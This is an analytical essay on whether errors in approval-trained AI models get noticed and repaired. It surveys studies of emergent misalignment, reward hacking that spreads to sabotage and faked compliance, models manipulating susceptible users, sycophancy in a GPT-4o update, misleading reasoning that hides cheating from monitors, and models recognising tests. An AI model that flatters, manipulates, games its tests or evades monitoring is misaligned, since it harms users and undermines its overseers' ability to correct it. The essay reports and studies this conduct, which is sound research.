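An AI checker that learned from the same raters may overlook what they overlook. Suppose a model makes 1,000 errors and people notice 400 of them. A checker that learned from those people catches 95% of the 400 but only 10% of the other 600, for a total of 440, or 44%. But a company that tests the checker on known errors will measure 95%, because those are the errors people noticed. The company may then reasonably but wrongly decide that it needs fewer human reviewers.

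The checker still helps, since it doesn't get tired and catches 60 errors that people would have missed. If it caught half of the errors people miss, instead of a tenth, the number left undetected would fall from 540 to 300.

The reward models in Wen's experiment were checkers of this kind, and they did share the fault. They were trained on human judgments and gave high scores to persuasive wrong arguments, and the human evaluators then accepted more of those arguments. Chandna and colleagues also used a reward model trained on human preferences, but they let it compare each argument with the passage. When they removed the passages, most of the gain in accuracy disappeared. Evidently, a checker trained on human preferences can still be useful if it has access to the evidence.

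This suggests why some checkers deserve more trust than others. Lean does not learn from ratings, so it cannot pick up the raters' blind spots. A model that runs a program, looks up a citation or repeats a calculation has evidence beyond the author's confidence, even if approval shaped part of its training. A model that only reads and grades an essay on foreign policy has much less evidence to use. Using a checker from another company may help, unless both companies trained their models on similar people's preferences.

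Companies can measure the problem if they have answers that people accepted but an independent source has shown to be wrong, like the programs that passed the evaluators' tests but failed the full test set. Wen and colleagues observed that most research on AI-assisted evaluation had not tested its methods on misleading errors like these. A checker that did well on them would be strong evidence for the objection in coding and similar work. But nobody yet has a collection of known errors for testing a checker on advice whose faults appear after ten years, or never.

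## Do the errors stay scattered?

Suppose a nurse catches a chatbot giving the wrong dose of a medicine. It may be a single slip, a habit that affects every answer about doses, or part of a wider carelessness that also affects answers about tax. The objection assumes that errors are local, but the word can mean three things:

- errors are independent, so one bad answer does not make others more likely at the same time;
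- a fault is confined to one kind of task;
- each fault hurts few people.

The objection's estimate of total harm depends on the errors being independent. Suppose a million people ask a model for advice every day, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a bad answer. If the errors are independent, about 1,000 people get bad answers each day, and the number rarely falls outside the range from 900 to 1,100. If instead a single cause spoils every answer on one day in 1,000, a million people get bad answers on that day and nobody does on the others. The average is the same, but a society can cope with the first pattern much more easily.

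Most cases lie between these extremes. If N people each have a chance p of a bad answer, and c is the correlation between any two people's errors, the daily number typically varies by

√(Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)c])

With a million people, this is about 32 if there is no correlation and about 3,200 if the correlation is 0.01, which is too small for anyone to notice by comparing two users.

Errors are easier to repair when they stay confined to one kind of task, because engineers look for a fault where users report problems. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that systems earn trust in minor tasks requires errors in different tasks to be related. A hospital can treat a model's good record with recipes as evidence about its medical advice only if a model that is bad at one tends to be bad at the other.

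The objection is stronger if an error has few victims, since less harm is done before it is repaired, but there must be enough victims complaining for the error to be detected.

### Faults that spread to other tasks

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on one narrow fault can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects. They gave GPT-4o extra training, called fine-tuning, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and no warning about it. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

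Betley's team also trained comparison models on two other sets of examples, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). In one set, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. In the other, it still wrote insecure code, but the users had a legitimate reason to ask for it, such as teaching. Neither set made the models misbehave broadly. The team suggested that an assistant looks malicious when it secretly adds security holes to someone's program, but not when it supplies examples for a class.

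Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not cause this kind of misbehaviour. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more of it than absurd ones, which counts against the objection because approval training tends to leave the subtle errors. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a small open model gave acceptable answers more than 95% of the time before training on bad advice, and misaligned ones more than 40% of the time afterwards.

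In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor and colleagues trained models on demonstrations of reward hacking in harmless tasks, and reported that the models then showed other misaligned behaviour. Reward hacking is closer to approval gaming than deliberate security holes are, but the models still learned it by copying prepared examples.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, instead let a model learn to cheat through reinforcement learning, following an earlier study by Anthropic. They gave 103 programming problems with wrong tests to Llama 3.3 70B, and the instructions hinted at ways to pass without solving the problem. The models that learned to cheat eventually did so almost every time. They also misbehaved more on three broader tests, one of which gave them a chance to frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Misbehaviour on these tests did not increase in models trained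 with the loopholes closed, or in models that cheated after their training instructions described the cheating as acceptable. As with Betley's teaching examples, training on the same conduct led to much less broader misbehaviour when the instructions gave that conduct an innocent meaning.

Later work has found limits to the spread. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity on harmful training examples and on 822 other requests before training it on the harmful examples. The more a request's activity resembled the average for the training examples, the more harmful the trained model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the rank correlation between distance from that average and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that harm always fell with distance. Presenting the same content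 as code instead of advice cut the misbehaviour by about half. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also describe the effect as broad but uneven.

This is a disagreement about what the model learns. Wang and colleagues found internal features linked to toxic and sarcastic characters, and suggested that training on bad answers strengthens such a character, which then appears everywhere. Li and colleagues object that a model trained on bad examples shows a consistent decline with distance, whereas a model told to act evil does not. If they are right, the fault is partly confined, but its limits don't match subjects as people understand them. Few customers would guess that a model that gives bad advice about brakes might also suggest robbing a bank. A company can measure the distance inside its own model, so the finding helps the company more than its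 customers.

### Is this what approval training does?

Most of these experiments used deliberately wrong answers, and many used nothing else. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, misbehaviour appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was bad. Approval training might involve similar proportions of bad answers on hard questions like those Wen's team used. But a company also trains its models on many easier questions, where most approved answers are right.

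Honest mistakes also seem to spread much less than deliberate ones. Wang's team trained GPT-4o on faulty mathematics and insecure code from ordinary human work. As long as the models remained coherent, fewer than 1% of their answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. This is probably the best evidence that errors stay confined, because the errors raters overlook are mostly honest mistakes.

Reward hacking gave a more worrying result. A version of OpenAI's o3-mini learned to cheat on about 80% of its programming tasks, yet scored zero on Wang's main test, which looked for malice and for encouragement of crime or unethical acts. But it became more likely to give confident answers that it could have obtained only with tools it didn't have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its task. Users have no easy way to recognise an invented search result, so they are less likely to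 report one than to report a chatbot that praises Nazis.

*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether training on approval itself produces errors that spread. One AI model played a therapist, and another played its clients and rated the conversations. Some clients had "biased" attitudes that could lead them to reward harmful answers. Hu's team trained the therapist model on the 10,000 highest-rated conversations, then tested it for deception in other situations.

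| Share of biased clients | Deceptive answers on the separate test |
|---|---|
| none | 27.9% |
| 10% | 30.5% |
| 20% | 28.8% |
| 50% | 33.5% |
| 100% | 36.5% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the rise when 10% of clients are biased, but it is less than three points above the result with no biased clients, and most of it disappears at 20%. The increase is clearer when at least half the clients are biased, which would be unusual. There is good evidence that the effects of training on cheating can spread beyond the task, but still little evidence that the effects of ordinary approval training do.

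### A few susceptible users

A fault can also go unnoticed because it affects only a few people. This happens more easily when a company trains on its users' own ratings, because the model has some information about the person who will rate its response.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B on ratings from simulated users in four settings.

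| Setting | What the user brought | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | a harmful urge, such as gambling or violence | to encourage it |
| Booking | a request for a ticket, table or room, which the booking tool could not fulfil | to claim success or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | doubts about trying something harmful, such as smoking | to leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | a question that revealed the user's opinions | to agree, however extreme the opinions were |

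In these runs, all the users rewarded the bad behaviour. That is plausible when a booking fails, because users can't see the failure, but most people in therapy would presumably object to being told to keep gambling. Williams's team therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only a few susceptible users. Even when these made up 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else proper advice.

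A simple example shows how selection can produce this without a plan. Suppose susceptible users rate encouragement 9 out of 10 and good advice 4, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and good advice 8. If 2% of users are susceptible, a model that encourages everybody averages 2.14, and one that gives everybody good advice averages 7.92. A model that encourages the susceptible users and gives everyone else good advice averages 8.02. The gain is only a tenth of a point, but a reliable difference is enough for training to favour that model.

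The model could tell the groups apart because it was given a short description of each user, which made the susceptible ones seem gullible or dependent on the therapist. A less obvious clue was enough in another run, where the descriptions differed only in the user's favourite colour and the model learned to encourage the users who liked red. When the descriptions were identical, the model had to identify susceptible users through conversation and was less accurate, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

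Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first was to mix examples of safe behaviour into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This hardly reduced harm in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. The second was to have another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about successful bookings and instead learned to discourage people from booking. That is harder to notice, because a traveller would discover a false booking at the airport, while someone who decides against a trip may never suspect the chatbot.

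Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't reveal the problem either. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained therapy model scored about the same as the original, because the tests measured its general behaviour, which was good.

All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the susceptible ones were easy to exploit. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that paid raters are harder to target, since a model usually knows nothing about the individual who will judge its answer. A model trained like InstructGPT can therefore exploit only the mistakes that raters tend to share. The experiments show what training on user ratings can select for, but not how often such selection happens in real products.

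Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming that someone was the victim of a conspiracy. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, which the system found in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average.

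This fits Williams's results, although it does not show that training on approval caused the behaviour. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured potential harm, because a transcript rarely records what the user did next. The low rate supports the objection if we consider only a typical user. But at a rate of one in 10,000, a service with 1.2 billion weekly users would have 120,000 such conversations every week if each user had one conversation a week.

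### One model, many users

A bad human adviser can mislead only a limited number of clients, and other advisers make different mistakes. A popular AI model advises millions of people using the same weights, so a habit learned in training reaches all of them on the day of release. If that habit misled 2 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, it would mislead 24 million people.

Even when many people use the same model, a fault that depends on an unusual question will hurt them one at a time, because they ask different questions on different days. The danger is greater when an event makes many people ask the same thing. During an epidemic, millions might describe the same symptom in the same week. If the model tended to reassure worried people because they rated reassurance highly, most of them would get the same bad advice when hospitals were least able to treat those it harmed.

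Competition might limit how far errors spread. If four companies with unrelated faults each served a quarter of the market, a fault in one model would reach a quarter of the people. But different companies' models probably share some faults, because their raters are alike. Other faults will come from something peculiar to one company's training, and customers who compare models could notice those.

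### Scattered enough and regular enough

The more widely an error is shared, the easier it is to notice, but the more harm it does before it is repaired. The objection holds only if errors are scattered enough to be harmless and regular enough for somebody to find. The overly flattering version of GPT-4o reached everyone, and people noticed within days. Williams's therapist model harmed one user in fifty and passed the standard tests.

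Attempts to reduce a fault can also make it harder to find. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but it did so 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

They found the same pattern after mixing Betley's insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the usual test questions were misaligned. When the instructions also asked for the answer formatted as Python code, 25% were misaligned, and the figure was still 22% with only 20% insecure code. This casts some doubt on the proportions of bad data that looked safe in Wang's mixtures, since those results came from ordinary test questions. Wang's team did find a warning sign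 inside the model, where the feature linked to toxic characters became more active with as little as 5% bad data.

Repair can have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues needed only about 120 examples of secure code to remove nearly all the misbehaviour that their test could detect. Dubiński and colleagues used 10,000 examples of good conversation, and their model still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when the instructions resembled its earlier coding work, about ten times the rate with other instructions. The repaired model is a large improvement for most purposes, but fewer people will encounter the remaining fault and fewer testers will find it.

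Some scattered faults are hard to notice only because they are rare. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media readers. One model's sales pitches misrepresented the product 0.91% of the time before training and 1.43% after it. (Another model's social media posts contained less disinformation after training.) No customer could notice an increase that small. An auditor who compared pitches with the true product descriptions would need about 6,700 pitches from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. The auditor could afford to check that many by having AI read them.

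Faults that affect particular people are harder to find, because the auditor has to know where to look. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's conversations resemble therapy, 2% of those involve susceptible users, and the chatbot always treats these users badly. An auditor who reads conversations at random needs about 15,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad case. If the auditor reads only therapy conversations, about 150 are enough. Both figures assume that the auditor recognises a bad case on sight.

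Errors can be both small and easy to find when many people suffer the same mistake at different times and somebody can put the cases together. Imagine that a chatbot misstates one tax rule, and each person who relies on it loses $100. If one victim in a hundred complains, and the company acts after 50 complaints that mention the rule, 5,000 people will have lost a total of $500,000. The harm is scattered, but every complaint is about the same rule. The objection describes cases like this, and there are probably a great many of them.

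Flattery has no such common form. One user hears that his business plan is brilliant, another that her neighbours are spying on her, and any complaints they make will have no subject in common. A tester could find the fault by keeping the question the same and changing the description of the user. Trying 20 traits one at a time is easy, but 20 yes-or-no traits have more than a million combinations, and few testers would think to include favourite colour. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting conversations from training, which contain the clues the model learned from, so testers don't have to guess them. Normally, only the company that trained the model can do this.

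## Does retraining remove the fault once it is found?

A company that finds a fault in a model can give the model new instructions, go back to an older version or train the fault away. OpenAI did all three after an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made it flatter users heavily. The company withdrew the update within days.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI tests many small training changes separately, then combines the promising ones into an update. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each answer on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, used fresher data and changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked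 beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The new model did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which measure answers to fixed sets of prompts, and in an A/B test, in which OpenAI tracked the ratings, preferences and usage of a small number of users. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not report sycophancy specifically. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but its launch process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh the good test results against a few testers' unease, and it decided to launch the model.

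The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides praising users, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

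The GPT‑4o case is close to what the objection predicts. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. But the company recognised the fault about three days after the rollout began and had removed it about two days later. It did not need to know which change had caused the fault, because restoring the old version reversed all of them.

But every formal measure had favored the faulty update. The A/B test mainly measured approval, and the update had made the model better at winning approval, so a good result was weak evidence that the model was good for its users. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's account, thought the biggest mistake was to let the automated tests and A/B tests overrule the testers. OpenAI agreed that it had made the wrong call, and promised to block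 future launches on the basis of testers' impressions even when the test results were good. The flattery was also extreme enough for people to notice. An update that added a tenth as much flattery would presumably have passed the same tests, and the testers might not have noticed anything wrong.

### A prompt, a rollback and a new model

OpenAI took hours to change the prompt and about a day to restore the old version. It released its retrained model, GPT-5, on 7 August, just over three months later. The difference fits Shah's point that companies can change filters outside a model much faster than the model's weights. Shah also told Wiblin that his team's main difficulty used to be working out what to do, and was now getting it into the product.

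Restoring the old version removed only the sycophancy that the update had added. OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April, so the restored version was less sycophantic but still had the problem. Changing the system prompt did not fully fix it either. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that system prompts are easy to modify but affect a model's answers less than further training does.

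For GPT-5, OpenAI therefore scored the model's replies for sycophancy in conversations resembling real ones, and used the score as part of the reward in training to reduce it. On an offline test where lower is better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early trials with real users, GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies less often than GPT-4o did, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

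Related faults needed further work. According to the card, emotional dependence on the model was hard to measure, partly because it seemed to be rare. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an October update, made after consulting more than 170 mental health experts. The update reduced unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65% to 80%. OpenAI relied on specialists to judge what a good reply was, and their judgment is a better guide than a distressed person's thumbs-up.

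### Removing the cause or the symptom

If a model scores lower for flattery after retraining, it may have lost its tendency to please people at the expense of the truth, in which case retraining has removed the cause. Or it may have lost only the forms of flattery that the scoring method detects, and still flatter people in other ways or in situations that the training did not cover.

Holden Karnofsky worries that retraining may improve models only on the surface while larger risks remain. In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he imagines companies that train customer-service models partly on customers' satisfaction ratings. Some of these models give false information about products or explain how to do dangerous things, so the companies penalise such answers in training. This works "as far as anyone can tell". The problems become much rarer, and some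 people conclude that the market has taken care of safety.

Later in his story, AI systems learn to plan around the chance of getting caught. One character points to a chart showing a steep fall in incidents, and another replies that the systems may have become better at hiding them. The systems in the story are scheming, but a chart like this could mislead even without scheming. If training penalises only the flattery that a grader recognises, it can favour flattery that the grader misses, as Wentworth argued about human judges.

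The size of this effect matters, and a simple formula helps:

measured rate = true rate × share of cases the grader catches

Among free users, GPT-5's measured rate of sycophancy was 31% of GPT-4o's. If the grader caught the same share of cases in both models, sycophancy fell by 69%. The improvement would be entirely illusory only if the grader had become much worse at spotting sycophancy, for example catching 80% of cases in GPT-4o but only 25% in GPT-5. Wen's human evaluators rejected 59% of the wrong answers before training with the task-specific reward and about 35% afterwards. If the detection rate of OpenAI's grader fell by the same proportion, sycophancy fell by about 48%. So a good part of the improvement is probably real, even on this fairly pessimistic assumption. OpenAI could get a more exact estimate by having specialists read a sample of replies from both models that the grader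 had passed.

### Has sycophancy fallen since?

Anthropic has tested its Claude models for sycophancy since 2022. In late 2025, it described an audit that covers sycophancy and the encouragement of delusions. One Claude model acts out a worrying situation over dozens of exchanges with the model being tested, and another grades the transcript. Anthropic had previously considered Opus 4.1, the older model in the comparison, very good in this respect.

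The next spring, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 real conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when the user pushed back and 9% when the user did not. Anthropic then invented relationship problems in which users push back in the same ways, and trained its next models on them, with another copy of Claude grading the answers.

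To test the result, Anthropic gave the new models the first part of real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, and had them continue. In conversations about relationships, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. It also improved on other kinds of personal advice, as one would expect if the training had affected a general tendency. But Anthropic had changed many other things between the two models, and it did not say how much the new training data had contributed.

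Studies that follow several generations of models or compare models from many companies are less encouraging. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) scored three generations of Google's Gemini. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) counted the considerations that models offered for and against the user's view. A Russian news article by Губайловский, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reports that Owen Queen of Stanford University and a colleague gave twenty models the prompts that earlier papers had used to demonstrate 50 well-known quirks.

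| Models | Source of the figures | Change in sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 (2025) | OpenAI | down 69% to 75% in early live trials |
| Claude Opus 4.1 to the 4.5 models (2025) | Anthropic | down 70% to 85% in simulated conversations |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 (2026) | Anthropic | down by about half on relationships |
| Gemini 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 | *The Granularity Gap* | average score 1.43, then 1.83, then 1.48 |
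| Many companies' models since 2024 | *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* | slightly up, not statistically significant |
| Twenty models, mid-2024 to late 2026 | Губайловский | up |

The companies' tests show large falls in sycophancy, and the broader comparisons show none. Both may be right, because they measure different things. Companies test for behaviour they have decided to remove, such as telling someone that a partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing one side of the story. Counting the considerations in a model's answer also picks up a mild lean towards whatever the user already thinks, which perhaps nobody has tried to remove. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found this lean in every model it tested.

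That study also gives the objection some support. Even if the slight upward trend continued, models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the study's deliberately sycophantic chatbots, which did not polarise people's choices. Mild sycophancy may therefore do little harm, at least to the decisions tested.

Nearly half of the 50 quirks on Queen's list had practically vanished, on average about 16 months after a paper first described them. The newest models hardly ever cited works that do not exist. Only three quirks had grown stronger, and one of them was the habit of agreeing with the user. This difference may arise because anyone can look up an invented reference, while a user who is told he is right has less reason to check. One contrast is weak evidence for this, since the quirks on the list, which also include stereotypes and arithmetic errors, differ in many ways besides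 how easily people notice them.

A repair may also fail to carry over to the next model. Gemini 2.5 was worse than its predecessor, though the difference was small by the usual standards, and Gemini 3.0 only returned to the starting level. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety document for the models that became ChatGPT's defaults that August, has no section on sycophancy, so there is no figure to compare with GPT-5's. It does report results from long simulated conversations about self-harm in which users press the model hard. In June, 3.3% of the previous default model's replies broke the company's rules, and in August 9.9% of the new model's did. OpenAI saw no such increase in trials with real users and was investigating the discrepancy. Either the simulation exaggerated the problem or the live trial missed it, and a company that ran only one of them would not have found the discrepancy.

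### What the tests can miss

Many sycophancy tests are short, but the failures tend to come late in a conversation. *FIGS* (2026) followed conversations through five user messages and found only 6% of the sycophantic failures, and 1% of the most severe ones, in the model's first reply. A company that tested and retrained on single replies could get an excellent score and leave most of the fault in place.

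The wording of a test also affects its results. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) re-examined a benchmark that compared objections made at different points in a conversation. The objections also differed in whether they named another answer, so the published gap combined the effect of timing with the effect of naming an alternative. That difference matters because, according to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), when the user's objection names an alternative, most trained assistants abandon firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

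The same study measured 13 versions of open models at successive stages of training and found that two habits, both called sycophancy, had different origins. Models deferred to claims in the prompt even before they were trained as assistants, presumably because they had learned this from ordinary text. They rarely dropped an answer just because the user objected until developers trained them as assistants, after which they all did. Better approval signals might therefore fix the second habit without changing the first. But training as an assistant also includes imitating good answers, so approval may not be the only cause even of the second habit.

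*SPINE* (2026) kept models under pressure for many turns. It notes that safety training penalises a model for endorsing stereotypes, but no comparable training teaches it to stand by a correct fact when someone keeps disputing it. This helps the objection in one respect, because it suggests that companies have not yet tried the obvious remedy.

A model can also avoid flattery without becoming more truthful. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compared newer models such as GPT-4o mini with older ones and found that the newer models agreed with users much less but gave many more neutral answers on disputed questions. Neutrality may be right on abortion and atheism, but if a user asks whether a business plan is sound and it plainly isn't, a neutral answer doesn't tell them so.

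Too little sycophancy is also a fault. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more discouraging, dismissive or moralising replies, which it called "wet blanket" replies. A company therefore has to choose a balance, and its users' preferences influence the choice. In Anthropic's late 2025 tests, models had to continue a broad set of older conversations in which Claude might already have been sycophantic. Haiku 4.5 corrected course in 37% of them and Opus 4.5 in only 10%, although both had done very well in the simulated audits. Some of the conversations may have needed no correction. But Anthropic thought the difference came from training Haiku to push back more, which users sometimes found excessive, and it had reduced that tendency in Opus to keep the model friendly.

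Models have also become better at recognising tests. Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, though Anthropic had seen only modest effects on behaviour. Partly for this reason, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable. This can matter even if a model is not scheming, because training could make good behaviour depend on whether a prompt looks like a test. Dubiński and colleagues' experiment with poisonous recipes similarly produced a fault that appeared in prompts about fishing trips but not in those about road trips.

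### Cured in conversation, faulty at work

The clearest case of a partial repair comes from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in its instructions or in invented documents added to its training. Then they trained it on real coding tasks that Anthropic used in production. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to passing tests. It sabotaged code, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to accept aims that it did not follow.

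MacDiarmid's team next applied ordinary safety training, using RLHF on chatbot-style requests. The model then behaved well in chatbot tests but continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools. A developer who ran only the chatbot tests would have concluded that the retraining had worked.

Other remedies did better. Preventing the model from cheating worked, as did safety training on a wider variety of situations and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that the cheating is acceptable. With inoculation prompting, the model still cheated but the cheating did not spread, as in Jose and Stastny's later experiment. This is fairly good news for correctability, provided developers know which situations their safety training left out.

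The experiment started from cheating on tests rather than winning people's approval, and the researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat. It is also uncertain how far the results generalise. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) repeated the experiment with four openly available models. The models had three ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests could run. Most of the models learned to cheat, but their wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. One small model framed a colleague in 65% of trials of one test, but gave misaligned answers only 2.5% and 5.5% of the time in two others. In one version of the experiment, the largest model became less misaligned than before.

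Inoculation prompting did not clearly work for Golechha and colleagues either. On the two tests that showed the most misbehaviour, models trained with such prompts had the worst results. They tried this on only one small model, and they suspect that open models may associate cheating with immorality less strongly than Claude does. If so, both the fault and the remedy depend on what a model has already learned about cheating, and a remedy that works at one company may fail at another.

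Golechha and colleagues also found a case where the symptom vanished but the fault remained. In two comparisons, with a higher penalty for drifting from the original model (the safeguard Lambert describes), the model still cheated, but its written reasoning was more misleading. It described an honest attempt at the problem and then submitted the cheat. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have thought the model had improved. Two comparisons are too few to settle the matter, and they present the link to the penalty as a hypothesis.

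### Telling the two apart

The best evidence that retraining has removed a cause is improvement in areas the training did not target, measured by something other than approval. OpenAI's results on factual errors come close to this. It tested the August 2026 models on three sets of prompts: conversations in which users had reported a factual error, other conversations full of factual claims, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A grading model with web access looked for mistakes. The larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made roughly 60% fewer errors on all three sets. The smaller one made about 30% fewer on the first two and more than 60% fewer on the high-stakes questions. If training had removed only the errors that users notice, the gain should have been largest on the first set. Some of the improvement may simply reflect more capable models, though users benefit either way.

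An earlier repair seems to have worked only partly. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sometimes claimed to have done things it had not done. To correct this in GPT-5, the company trained the model on impossible tasks, such as coding jobs with no network access, web searches with broken tools and questions about missing pictures, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do them. The first three tests below resemble that training, and the last is a public benchmark of questions that a model should decline to answer.

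| Test | o3 | GPT-5 (reasoning model) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive replies, coding with an obstacle | 47% | 17% | 64% |
| Deceptive replies, broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% | 82% |
| Deceptive replies, missing pictures | 87% | 9% | 90% |
| Failures to decline, public benchmark | 56% | 47% | 16% |

OpenAI's published rates imply that the improvement was four to six times as large on the tests that resembled the training as on the public benchmark. The public benchmark may just be harder, since a subtly flawed question is harder to notice than a missing picture. But the same pattern would be expected if the model had learned to be honest mainly about the kinds of obstacle it had practised on.

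A controlled experiment would be more convincing than any of these comparisons. A company could train a model twice, with and without the suspect reward signal, and compare the results on tests used in neither run. OpenAI could have done this with the thumbs-up signal from April 2025, but its account offers only an early assessment of what went wrong. Such an experiment takes computing power and staff time that could go into the next model, which may be why companies seldom publish one.

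Sometimes a fault may have no single cause. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models in 2026, Anthropic looked for a root cause of the misbehaviour but could not identify one. Its audits before release had not indicated anything so severe. The biased reasoning it observed had become less common in later models, and the company suspected that new training environments had caused the decline. It has since added tests for what went wrong, including a hacking exercise designed to look like a setup mistake, which the model cannot solve without exceeding its permission. If Anthropic also trains future models on exercises of this kind, it will need different ones to test whether the training worked.

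## Do complaints and competition expose the errors?

Complaints and lost business give companies a commercial reason to repair a faulty product, but only if customers can tell that something is wrong. Economists have studied what happens when customers can't tell, mostly for used cars and surgeons, and their results apply fairly well to AI.

### Goods that buyers cannot judge

George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the market for "lemons", American slang for bad cars, is the classic account of what happens when buyers can't judge quality. Suppose half the used cars in a town are good, and each is worth $10,000 to a buyer and $8,000 to its owner. The other half are lemons, each worth $4,000 to a buyer and $3,000 to its owner. Buyers can't tell which is which, so they offer the average value, $7,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price. Buyers work out that only lemons are left, and the price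 falls to $4,000 or less. The good cars go unsold, even though selling them would have benefited both sides.

An AI company could be in the same position as the owner of a good car. If customers can't distinguish a model that gives sound advice 95% of the time from one that manages 90%, the company can't charge more for the better one and has less reason to pay for the improvement. Akerlof noted that guarantees and brand names help with this problem, but his sellers know which cars are bad. In approval gaming, the company may be as mistaken as its customers about which answers are bad, because it relied on similar people's ratings to build the model.

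Also in 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which people can judge before they buy, from experience goods, which they can judge only by using them. A coat chosen for its colour is a search good, and a tin of tuna is an experience good. Three years later, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality the buyer can't judge even afterwards. One of their examples was the removal of an appendix. The patient feels the same after the operation whether or not the appendix was diseased, and so may thank a surgeon who operated needlessly.

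AI outputs fall all along this scale, and a single answer can contain faults of every kind.

| Use | A fault the user can check for first | A fault that shows in use | A fault that may never show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding help | the program does not run | it crashes on unusual input | an intruder uses a security hole and leaves no trace |
| Legal research | the cited case does not exist | the judge rejects the argument | a stronger argument was available |
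| Medical advice | the dose contradicts the leaflet | the medicine causes a rash | the illness would have passed without it |
| Personal advice | the answer muddles the facts the user gave | a friend takes offence at the suggested message | an apology would have saved the friendship |

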